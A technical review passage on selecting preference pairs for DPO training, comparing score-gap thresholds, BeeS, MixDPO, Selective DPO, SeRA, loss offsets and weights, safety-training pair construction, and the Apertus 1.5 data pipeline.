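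$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Here are some examples:

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Combined $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

BeeS has no fixed threshold; it ranks the pairs by $P$ and keeps as many as the developer wants, usually the top 10%. Deng and colleagues describe this as a strict rule that moves a pair down the ranking if any scorer gives it a small gap. The third row fits that description, but the fourth doesn't, because its second score casts doubt on the label and the pair still ranks above one that both scorers rate at 0.80.

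The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B on 6,000 pairs, 10% of the data. One dataset was UltraFeedback. In the other, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written five answers to each prompt, and a reward model had paired the best with the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

| Starting model and data | All pairs | Random 10% | Widest Skywork gaps | Widest implicit gaps | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
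| Base, UltraFeedback | 17.3% | 12.3% | 16.6% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 28.6% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| Base, Llama's answers | 19.9% | 11.6% | 21.1% | 18.9% | 21.7% |
| Instruct, Llama's answers | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.1% | 33.7% | 36.4% |

The selected tenth beat the full dataset every time, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. Random tenths did worse than the full dataset, so shorter training alone doesn't explain the gain. BeeS beat the better single gap by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. But the implicit gap was better on UltraFeedback, while Skywork's was better on Llama's answers. A developer who doesn't know which scorer suits the data may therefore still want both.

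The difference between scorers was larger on older, human-labelled data. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 2,000 pairs from each dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries of forum posts, training on the pairs with the widest Skywork gaps gave a win rate of 66.3%, compared with 30.8% for the widest implicit gaps. BeeS gave 83.3%, and using all the data gave 36.8%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the widest Skywork gaps gave 82.3%, slightly below the 84.3% from a random selection, while the widest implicit gaps gave 92.3%.

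Other models also improved with a tenth of UltraFeedback, but by different amounts. Compared with using the full dataset, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral 7B, from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, and only from 50.0% to 50.2% for Qwen2.5 14B.

Selection also helped when the model wrote new answers in each of three rounds. The standard method used pairs from 20,000 prompts per round, while BeeS kept 5,000 of those pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished at 48.5% with BeeS and 44.5% with the standard method. The standard pairs had the widest score gap for each prompt under one reward model, but many were ambiguous under a second reward model of similar quality.

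The two results are compatible, although Deng and colleagues favour the widest gaps and Xiao and colleagues warn against them. The pairs that BeeS selected came from only a few answers per prompt, so a rejected answer was rarely a failure that the model would produce only once in several hundred attempts. BeeS also selects among prompts, and may filter out those whose answers are all about equally good. Together, the papers suggest that wide gaps help as long as the rejected answer is one the model might plausibly write.

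### What the theory of wide gaps assumes

Deng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring wide gaps, based on how label noise affects a reward model. Suppose the true reward gap is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the better answer 73% of the time. Suppose an error then adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, so that the labels follow a gap of either 3 or −1. The better answer wins 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, or 61% on average. That average corresponds to a gap of only 0.45, so a reward model trained on these labels learns less than half of the true gap, an effect the paper calls parameter shrinkage.

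Choosing pairs with wide observed gaps works in the opposite direction and can overcorrect. If the developer keeps only the cases where the observed gap is 3, 95% of the labels are correct, but the model learns a gap of 3 instead of 1. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If the model can separate every pair perfectly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its parameters, so training needs a penalty or an early stop. Their proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which is much simpler than a whole language model.

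Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, make a different argument, that wide gaps speed up training. They call a pair useful if two gaps are both at least $\varepsilon$: the true reward gap and the log-ratio difference between the trained model and the reference. When training draws pairs uniformly, they derive this bound on the smallest gradient over $T$ steps:

$$\min_i \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i)\|^2 \le \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_1)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\sum_t \alpha_t} + 2\beta^2G^2(1+\gamma c_0)\frac{\sum_t \alpha_t^2}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

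Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$, $G$ is an upper limit on the gradient, and $\gamma$ is the share of pairs in which both gaps are wide. The constant $c_0 = \sigma(\beta\varepsilon)\sigma(-\beta\varepsilon) - 1$ is always negative, so a larger share of these pairs lowers the bound.

A second theorem covers training that draws the useful pairs $\mu$ times as often as uniform sampling would, and it replaces $\gamma c_0$ with $\mu\gamma c_0$. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $c_0$ is −0.9, the factor in the bound is 0.82 under uniform sampling and 0.46 when $\mu$ is 3. But Su and colleagues state that $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ were 0.5, the factor would be 0.91, which is worse than under uniform sampling. Their conclusion holds only if $\mu$ is above 1, so the stated range is probably a mistake.

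The assumptions are far from practice in other ways too:

- The model has one free parameter for each combination of prompt and answer, so what it learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones.
- The gradients stay below a fixed limit.
- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The first theorem draws answers uniformly from all possible answers, whereas a real model almost always writes from a tiny part of that set.

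The bound is also the wrong measure for choosing data, because a small gradient shows only that training has settled, and the model may still give poor answers. If the model already separates a pair widely and in the right order, that pair's gradient weight is close to zero, so a dataset full of such pairs produces a small gradient but leaves the model little to learn. Su and colleagues report no experiments, so their result is at best a reason to expect faster training. It doesn't conflict with the poor results of max-min selection from hundreds of answers.

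### Mixed pairs in safety training

Pairs that are easy to tell apart can do more damage in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the one behind Temporal Self-Rewarding) compared several ways to build pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of prompts that test whether models can be made to misbehave.

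GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The averages over the six models were:

| Chosen and rejected answers | Attacks successful according to GPT-4o | Range over the six models | Attacks successful by refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
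| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% | 54% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 22% | 4–39% | 36% |
| The dataset's human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% | 74% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 3–45% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% | 77% |
| A larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% | 85% |
| The dataset's human-chosen answer over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% | 86% |

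In the rows with "best and worst", a reward model ranked the answers. In the last three rows, the order depended only on who wrote each answer.

By GPT-4o's ratings, the model's own answers do best for all six models, but their lead over the eleven-model pool is modest. With 100 requests per model, several of the individual differences could be chance. The eleven-model pool does better by refusal-phrase count, but that measure is cruder because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. The last three methods fail much more clearly. They include the most obvious way to use a stronger model, treating its answer as the better one.

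Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to surface cues. If GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the trained model writes every rejected one, the model can lower its loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning anything about safety. They offer three pieces of evidence:

1. On pairs with GPT-4o as the winner, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. On the model's own ranked answers, it fell slowly.
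2. A simple linear classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected answers almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but much less well in the self-generated ones.
3. Across the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier found the pairs moderately hard to separate. Very easy pairs may teach only style, while very hard ones may have inconsistent labels or hardly differ in safety.

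A fast-falling loss is weak evidence by itself that a set of pairs will produce a good model. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell fastest on the pairs selected by BeeS, which produced their best models. But it fell about as quickly on pairs whose labels the scorers strongly disagreed with, and those produced some of the worst. The loss can fall quickly whenever a model learns to tell the two answers in each pair apart, even if it has learned the wrong difference.

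Wang and colleagues also tried to find the cue by removing candidates for it from the pairs with human-chosen answers. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time before any change. The rate was 49% after they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose two answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 requests, each of these rates could easily be off by 10 points, so none of the changes clearly helped, and the cue, if there is one, remains unidentified.

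The way the pairs are labelled may be a simpler explanation. If another model's answer is always labelled as preferred, the trained model's own answer is rejected even when it is a good refusal. DPO then lowers the probability of that refusal relative to the other answer. A reward model can correct this by ranking the refusal first. That would explain why pools of several models did much better than fixed pairings, even though both contain answers from other models. It would also mean that the comparison between GPT-4o's answers and self-generated pairs changes both which models write the answers and how the pairs are labelled.

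*More is Less* presents the problem as specific to safety. With pairs built by the same methods from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five general benchmarks varied by at most about two points. Some individual scores varied more, though. One Mistral model scored from 37% to 47% on MMLU and from 38% to 50% on TruthfulQA, depending on the method. Benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC are also multiple-choice, so they could miss a serious loss of quality in written answers. These results give little support to the abstract's claim that mixed data improves general performance, since the model's own ranked answers led to about the same averages.

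### A wide gap and an acceptable winner

Score gaps have another limitation in safety training because the chosen answer can score far higher than the rejected one and still be harmful. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two filters. Its method trains a short prefix, equivalent to 50 tokens, that goes in front of every input, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

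The chosen answer comes from a safer model and the rejected one from the model that needs the patch. A classifier gives each answer a risk score $S$, where a higher score is worse, and a pair must meet two conditions:

$$|S(y_l)-S(y_w)| > \tau_{\text{margin}} \quad\text{and}\quad S(y_w) < \tau_{\text{winner}}$$

For toxic language, the scores run from 0 to 1, the smallest gap is 0.3 and the limit for the winner is 0.5. Four made-up pairs show the effect:

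| Chosen answer's toxicity | Rejected answer's toxicity | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Kept |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Dropped, because the gap is too small |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Dropped, because the winner is too toxic |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Kept, although the label is wrong |

The formula allows the last row because it uses the absolute difference. Requiring $S(y_l) - S(y_w)$ to exceed the margin would rule that row out. The mistake may rarely matter for toxicity, since Arif and colleagues choose the least toxic of the safer model's 25 answers as the winner.

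COIG-P also sets a minimum standard, but applies it to both answers in a pair, which removes nearly every harmful answer from the dataset. The patching method applies its limit only to the preferred answer, so a very toxic answer can still serve as the rejected one. The patching method is therefore the better design for a developer who wants a model to avoid such answers.

The thresholds depend on the task here too. For gender bias, the minimum gap is only 0.1, on a score that combines the use of gendered words with the model's internal preference for male or female pronouns. For harmful requests, LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, must classify the safer model's answer as safe and the other model's answer as unsafe, with no numerical gap required.

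The patches greatly reduced toxicity. Given prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, Llama 2 7B gave at least one toxic answer to 99.2% of them without the patch and 12.5% with it, compared with 46.7% for the safer model that supplied the chosen answers. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 98.3% to 45.8%, compared with 35.8% for its safer model. Fluency got somewhat worse, with perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rising from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama 2 and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama 3.

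These pairs mix answers from two models, a setup that failed in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The better result here is likely due in part to filters that select answers by their content rather than by which model wrote them. For a harmful request, LlamaGuard-3 must classify an answer as unsafe before it can be the rejected one, which rules out good refusals from the unpatched model. The prefix was also trained with supervised fine-tuning on the safer model's answers before DPO, which helped preserve fluency. DPO without that stage also reduced toxicity, but perplexity rose sharply, so the filters alone did not stop the model from lowering its loss in ways that made its text less readable.

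## Experiments that keep small-gap pairs

A score-gap threshold discards both answers in a close pair, even though only their ranking is in doubt. If a judge scores one answer 8.0 and the other 8.2, it is hard to know which is better, but both are good and a model could learn from either. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 therefore keep some of the pairs that a filter would normally remove. Some of these experiments measure closeness by the gap in judge scores and others by the gap in implicit reward, which partly explains why their results seem to disagree.

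### MixDPO: imitating the chosen answer of a close pair

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a pair difficult if the judge's scores for its two responses differ by less than 0.5. UltraFeedback contains 7,387 such pairs, about an eighth of the dataset.

They first tested how well plain DPO works on close pairs. They sorted UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama 3 8B on each set. The wider the gaps, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained on sets of 2,000 pairs whose two answers had identical scores, so the labels carried no information about quality. This lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 3.7% to 2.7% when both answers were good and to 2.9% when both were bad, but raised Mistral 7B's from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively.

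Pang and colleagues attribute the problem to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. This can easily happen when the two answers share most of their wording, because a training step that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

Their method, MixDPO, first trains the model with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the remaining pairs, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. A wrong label does much less damage in supervised fine-tuning than in DPO. If the 8.0 answer was really better than the 8.2 answer, the model imitates a slightly worse answer, whereas DPO would push it away from the better one.

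The table compares MixDPO with plain DPO on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard is a set of demanding user requests, and the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
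| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but clearly lower on Arena-Hard with Llama. Its raw win rate with Llama is 22 points above its length-controlled one, compared with 7 points for DPO, which suggests that it writes much longer answers. The DPO models came from another team's public release, so differences in training settings may account for some of the gain.

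Testing whether close pairs are worth keeping requires comparing two options after the same first stage: fine-tuning on those pairs or dropping them. Pang and colleagues made this comparison and report that fine-tuning on the close pairs notably improved the length-controlled win rate but changed the raw one little. They only plot the results, so it isn't clear how much of the five-point gain comes from the close pairs and how much from sorting the others.

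The benefit also depends heavily on the gap limit. With a limit of 1.0, 18,653 pairs went to fine-tuning and the length-controlled win rate was 6.5%. With a limit of 1.5, 30,653 pairs did, and the win rate was 3.8%, practically the same as before preference training. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore seem more useful as preference pairs than as examples to imitate.

In another test, the researchers swapped the two tenths of the data with the smallest score gaps, so that DPO got the closest pairs and fine-tuning got the next closest. MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%, while its raw win rate of 30.3% stayed well above DPO's 16.8%. They present this as a sign that MixDPO tolerates noisy scores, but the remaining gain may come largely from longer answers.

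MixDPO doesn't require the chosen answer to be good, so even a pair scored 3.2 and 3.0 goes to fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a poor answer. A minimum score for the chosen answer, similar to the toxicity limit in Arif and colleagues' patching method, would be easy to add.

### Selective DPO: removing pairs that are too hard for the model

A pair can also be difficult because the model can't learn the difference between its answers, however obvious that difference is to a judge. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure this kind of difficulty with models that have never seen the pair:

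1. They split the dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Each model computes its DPO loss on the half it didn't train on.
3. They repeat this with two more random splits, which makes six models in total. Three of them have a held-out loss for any given pair, and the average is the pair's difficulty.
4. A new model trains with DPO on the easiest half of the pairs, from easy to hard.

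The DPO loss on a pair falls as its implicit reward gap $m$ rises, from 2.13 at $m = -2$ to 0.69 at $m = 0$ and 0.13 at $m = 2$. Keeping the pairs with the lowest held-out loss is therefore almost the same as keeping those with the largest implicit reward gaps.

This method, Selective DPO, achieved length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback of 27.1% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with published results of 15.1% and 18.2% for plain DPO. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from removing the hard ones. But the result may depend on the judge and the settings. When Pang and colleagues tested it on the same Llama model, it scored 8.9%, slightly below their 9.4% for plain DPO.

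Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs aren't just mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. But this reversal could only help if well over half of those labels were wrong. If 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. A more convincing test reversed only the labels that a reward model disagreed with, and the length-controlled win rate rose by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama.

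Their examples suggest that the harder pairs include both difficult tasks and doubtful labels. In the easiest pairs, the chosen answer is short and correct, and the rejected one is childish chatter full of giggling. Pairs of medium difficulty have correct labels but need skills such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks whether a sentence follows from a text about World Cup tickets. The chosen answer gushes about the World Cup without choosing an option, and the rejected one is "Yes." Other pairs train the model to avoid gushing answers, so it is reasonable for its ranking to contradict this label.

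Larger models did best when more of the hard pairs were kept. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep was about 64% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 81% with 14 billion. This is the best evidence that some hard pairs are useful but too difficult for small models to learn from, since wrong labels would still be wrong for a larger model.

Removing hard pairs can make a model lose useful skills. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the benchmark marks as wrong. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

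### Which end of the implicit reward gap to keep

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) also removes pairs with small implicit reward gaps, but measures the gap with the model being trained. The first of its three rounds uses all the pairs. Before each later round, SeRA ranks the original pairs by implicit reward gap and keeps the top 70%. It then fills the remaining 30% with pairs of the model's own answers, also chosen for their large gaps.

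Ko and colleagues used a 1.1-billion-parameter model to test the selection, without the added answers, on two human-labelled datasets. On Anthropic's dialogue data, its win rate was 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for three rounds of ordinary DPO. On summaries of forum posts, the win rates were 61.0% and 59.6%. These gains are modest, but they required no judge. The full method did even better when they deliberately reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, as we'd expect if the selection removes wrong labels.

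SeRA helped the smallest model most. A judge compared each trained model's answers to AlpacaEval questions with those of its fine-tuned starting version. The 1.1-billion-parameter model won 74.2% of the time when trained with SeRA and 64.5% with ordinary iterated DPO. Mistral 7B did slightly worse with SeRA (86.9%) than with ordinary DPO (89.0%).

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, do the reverse and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps. They measure the gap with a Llama 3 model that has already gone through preference training, and use the selected pairs to train a different model, Tülu 3 8B. The table gives its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

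| Dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected tenth matched or beat the full dataset every time, but the random tenth also did so on Skywork and came close on RLHFlow. The selected tenth's lead over the random tenth is therefore a better measure of the selection. That lead was only 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is small for any one dataset, but it appeared on all four.

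Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is larger when the implicit reward gap is small. But this weight depends on the gap in the model being trained, which starts at 0 for every pair, whatever gap the other model assigned. The weight also keeps growing as the gap becomes negative, rather than peaking at 0 as they state. They describe negative gaps as undesirable because the model prefers the rejected answer, yet they rank those pairs first.

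Another of their experiments suggests that the pairs with the lowest gaps do include many wrong labels. A reward model trained on the lowest-gap 10% of SHP scored 70.6% on RewardBench, compared with 68.8% for a random 10%, but one trained on only the lowest-gap 5% scored 62.8%. A shortage of data seems an unlikely reason for the drop, because that 5% still contains about 19,000 pairs. A model trained with about a third as many pairs, a random tenth of UltraFeedback, scored 70.2%, although the datasets differ in other ways.

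SeRA and the method of Qi and colleagues conflict. If their models ranked the pairs the same way, the 30% that SeRA removes would include all of the 10% that Qi and colleagues keep. Model size may explain some of the difference, since SeRA had no clear advantage on Mistral 7B and Qi and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model. But Selective DPO improved models of that size by removing the kind of pair that Qi and colleagues keep.

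Qi and colleagues also tested Selective DPO as a rival method. In DPO training, the pairs it selected gave no higher length-controlled win rate than random pairs on any of the four datasets, though they produced better reward models on all four. The DPO result is weak evidence against the method, because Qi and colleagues gave it only 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones. Nobody in these experiments trained the same model on equal numbers of pairs from the top, middle and bottom of one implicit-gap ranking, which would be the obvious way to find out which gaps work best.

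### A small judge gap and a small implicit gap

The judge's score gap depends on the two answers and the judge, and stays the same throughout training, whereas the implicit reward gap also depends on what the model has learned. A judge that can add should score a right answer to a sum well above a wrong one, but a model that can't add has no basis for preferring the right one. Conversely, two equally good answers can have a wide implicit gap if one is longer and the model has learned to favour length.

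Researchers disagree about how closely the two gaps are related in practice. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's score gaps were distributed similarly across easy, medium and difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues reported a clear positive correlation between score gaps and those same held-out losses. This would mean that pairs with wide score gaps are harder to learn, the opposite of what their method assumes, so they may have reversed the sign of the loss. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a reward model's gaps and implicit gaps on UltraFeedback, which agrees better with Gao and colleagues' result.

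Crossing the two measures gives four kinds of pair. The two examples in the top row come from Gao and colleagues, while the pancake recipes are made up:

| | Wide implicit gap: the model agrees with the label | Small or negative implicit gap: the model is unsure or disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Wide judge gap | The prompt asks for spaces in a run-together sentence. The chosen answer adds them, and the rejected one giggles about roof railings. | The prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is right, and the rejected one is wrong. |
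| Small judge gap | Two pancake recipes are equally good. The label favours the longer one, and so does the model. | The recipes are the same, but the label favours the shorter one. |

The top-right cell also contains pairs like the World Cup question, if the judge mislabelled them by a wide margin. The model is wrong about the sum and right about the World Cup, but you can't tell this from either gap.

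We can now see what each method does with each kind of pair:

| Method | Clear, model agrees | Clear, model disagrees | Unclear, model agrees | Unclear, model disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-gap threshold, as in COIG-P | DPO | DPO | dropped | dropped |
| MixDPO | DPO | DPO | imitates the chosen answer | imitates the chosen answer |
| Selective DPO and SeRA | DPO | mostly dropped | DPO | mostly dropped |
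| Lowest implicit gaps (Qi and colleagues) | dropped | DPO | dropped | DPO |

MixDPO is much closer to a judge-gap threshold than its paper's title suggests. Both exclude unclear pairs from DPO, and the only difference is that MixDPO still trains the model to imitate the chosen answers from those pairs. The evidence for imitating them comes from a narrow band of gaps below 0.5, so it doesn't show that COIG-P should have kept its pairs with a gap of 1.

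The more serious difference between the two methods is that a judge-gap threshold keeps clear pairs that the model gets wrong, while Selective DPO removes them. Selective DPO's better win rates suggest that many of these pairs do harm, but its worse maths scores suggest that some teach skills the model needs. Both can be true if these pairs include hard problems as well as wrong labels. A developer could send only these pairs to a second judge, with a reference solution where there is one, and keep those whose labels it confirms. This would require much less judging than scoring the whole dataset twice, though a small model might still not learn from the hardest problems.

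Selective DPO and SeRA risk keeping unclear pairs whose labels match the model's own preferences. If the model already favours long answers, both methods will tend to keep pairs whose labels favour length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO leads to longer answers. But Ko and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of a model trained on SeRA's selection followed answer length less closely than those of models trained on all the pairs, or on pairs chosen by GPT-4's score gap. They tested only the 1.1-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

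### Offsets and weights instead of a cut-off

A hard threshold also discards useful labels. In the noise model for COIG-P, 72% of labels are still right at a gap of 1. Developers can use the score gap in the loss instead, in two ways that fit into one formula for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -w \log \sigma(m - \delta)$$

Here $m$ is the implicit reward gap, $w$ is a weight and $\delta$ is an offset, also called a margin. Plain DPO has a weight of 1 and an offset of 0. A hard threshold sets the weight to 0 for every pair whose score gap is below it. An offset, like DLMA's margin, makes the model separate the two answers further before the pair loses its influence.

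*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests both options, using UltraFeedback's score gap as the offset in one version of DPO and as the weight in another. "DPO with an offset" (Amini and colleagues, 2024) is a method of the first type that takes its margins from a reward model.

A pair's push on the model is proportional to $w\,\sigma(\delta - m)$. The table compares this push for four pairs, first at the start of training, when $m$ is 0, and then once $m$ has reached 2:

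| Score gap | Threshold of 2 | Offset equal to the gap | Weight equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, then 0 | 0.55, then 0.14 | 0.10, then 0.02 |
| 1.9 | 0, then 0 | 0.87, then 0.48 | 0.95, then 0.23 |
| 2.1 | 0.50, then 0.12 | 0.89, then 0.52 | 1.05, then 0.25 |
| 4.0 | 0.50, then 0.12 | 0.98, then 0.88 | 2.00, then 0.48 |

Offsets and weights both treat the pairs with gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 almost alike, but they differ on very close pairs. With an offset, a pair with a gap of 0.2 starts with a push of 0.55, slightly more than in plain DPO, so the offset gives no protection if the label is wrong. A weight equal to the gap cuts the push to 0.10, which is closer to what a threshold is meant to do. Offsets are more useful for keeping wide-gap pairs from being learned too weakly.

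Like a threshold, both options depend on the judge's scale. Chittepu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by replacing scores with comparisons between pairs. An annotator compares two preference pairs and marks the one with the more obvious difference between its answers as the stronger pair. During training, the model's current implicit reward gap on the weaker pair becomes the offset for the stronger one. If the weaker pair has a gap of 1.5, the model must separate the answers in the stronger pair by more than 1.5. To keep training stable, they compute the offset with a slowly updated copy of the model and limit it to a fixed range.

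In the main experiments, the researchers used UltraFeedback's scores to determine which of two preference pairs was stronger, then discarded the scores. They sampled the comparisons in two ways, either so that every pair was the stronger one equally often, or at random, which made pairs with wide gaps the stronger one more often.

Treating all pairs equally gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the best accuracy at predicting preferences, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. It also beat the version that used the real score gaps as offsets. But the improvement came from pairs with small gaps, and accuracy on wide-gap pairs dropped, so learning to separate close pairs can take away from what the model learns from clear ones. It also doesn't necessarily teach the model to write well, since random sampling predicted preferences less accurately but led to better answers from the model.

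### Dropping pairs during training

Some losses stop using a pair once the model has learned it. One of them is SLiC-HF, which Ko and colleagues also combined with SeRA. Its loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1-m)$$

Under the SLiC-HF loss, a pair has full weight in the gradient until its implicit reward gap reaches 1, and then has no effect unless the gap falls below 1 again. In plain DPO, a pair with a gap of 1.1 still has a gradient weight of 0.25. SLiC-HF therefore filters out pairs that the model already separates well, while Selective DPO and SeRA remove those it separates badly. A mislabelled pair keeps its full weight under SLiC-HF if the model continues to prefer the response labelled as worse, so the labels still need to be checked.

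Adding SeRA to SLiC-HF helped little on AlpacaEval questions. The 1.1-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 70.8% of the time with SeRA and 70.6% without it, whereas SeRA added almost 10 points when used with ordinary DPO. On the other three test sets, SLiC-HF's results with SeRA ranged from 2.5 points worse to 3.7 points better.

SeRA ranks the whole dataset again before each round, so it can also bring a pair back, but it rarely does. The sets it selected in different rounds had an average overlap of 0.90, measured as the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Each set held 70% of the data, so about one selected pair in twenty changed. Most of SeRA's filtering would therefore have been the same if it had ranked the pairs only once, after the first round.

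## Pair selection in three models of 2026: Apertus 1.5, LLM-jp-4 and CantoneseLLM v2

Developers who train a model for release can't test one selection rule at a time. They have to choose the source of the answers, the scorer and the pairs to keep all at once. Three openly documented models of 2026 differ widely in these choices, although each was meant to serve a particular country or language.

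### Apertus 1.5: 24 writers and one judge

Apertus is a family of fully open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Version 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For this version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, 2026) took the prompts from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the developers of Olmo 3, discarding its answers and labels. They had 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters answer every prompt once. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the four aspects that UltraFeedback uses, with a separate request for each aspect. Rating all 6.2 million answers took about 25 million requests.

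The judge may reply only with a single digit. Xu and colleagues don't use the digit itself, but the probability $p_k$ that the judge gives to each of the five digits. The score for an aspect is the expected value

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

and the answer's final score is the average over the four aspects. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, and another answer a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely rating is 5 for both, so whole numbers would produce a tie, but the expected values are 4.5 and 4.9.

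Self-rewarding averages three ratings and Meta-Rewarding averages eleven, which estimates the same expected value less precisely. For the first answer, an average of three ratings would typically be off by about 0.4 and an average of eleven by about 0.2. But with expected-value scoring, this judge can't reason before it gives a digit, and reasoning more than halved GPT-4's mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. An expected value also doesn't show uncertainty, since an even split between 1 and 5 gives the same score as a confident 3.

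Max-min selection turned the answers into 245,898 pairs, one per prompt. The chosen answers average 4.90 and the rejected ones 1.13, so the mean score gap is 3.77 out of a possible 4. Apertus uses no gap threshold. A threshold of 2, which COIG-P uses on a ten-point scale, would remove only about 5,200 pairs, because 97.9% of the pairs have a gap of at least 2.

Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen answers, while three small models (EuroLLM 1.7B, Phi-4-mini and Ministral 3B) wrote 73% of the rejected ones. A wide score gap therefore often just means that a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model the other. A model trained on such pairs can lower its loss by learning to recognise the strong and weak models' styles, which may be what went wrong in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments.

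Many of the rejected answers may also be broken text. Phi-4-mini has about 4 billion parameters, yet its answers averaged 1.82, below the 2.19 of a Qwen model an eighth of its size. All the models wrote at the same fairly high randomness setting, with their own defaults for everything else, which probably worked badly for some of them.

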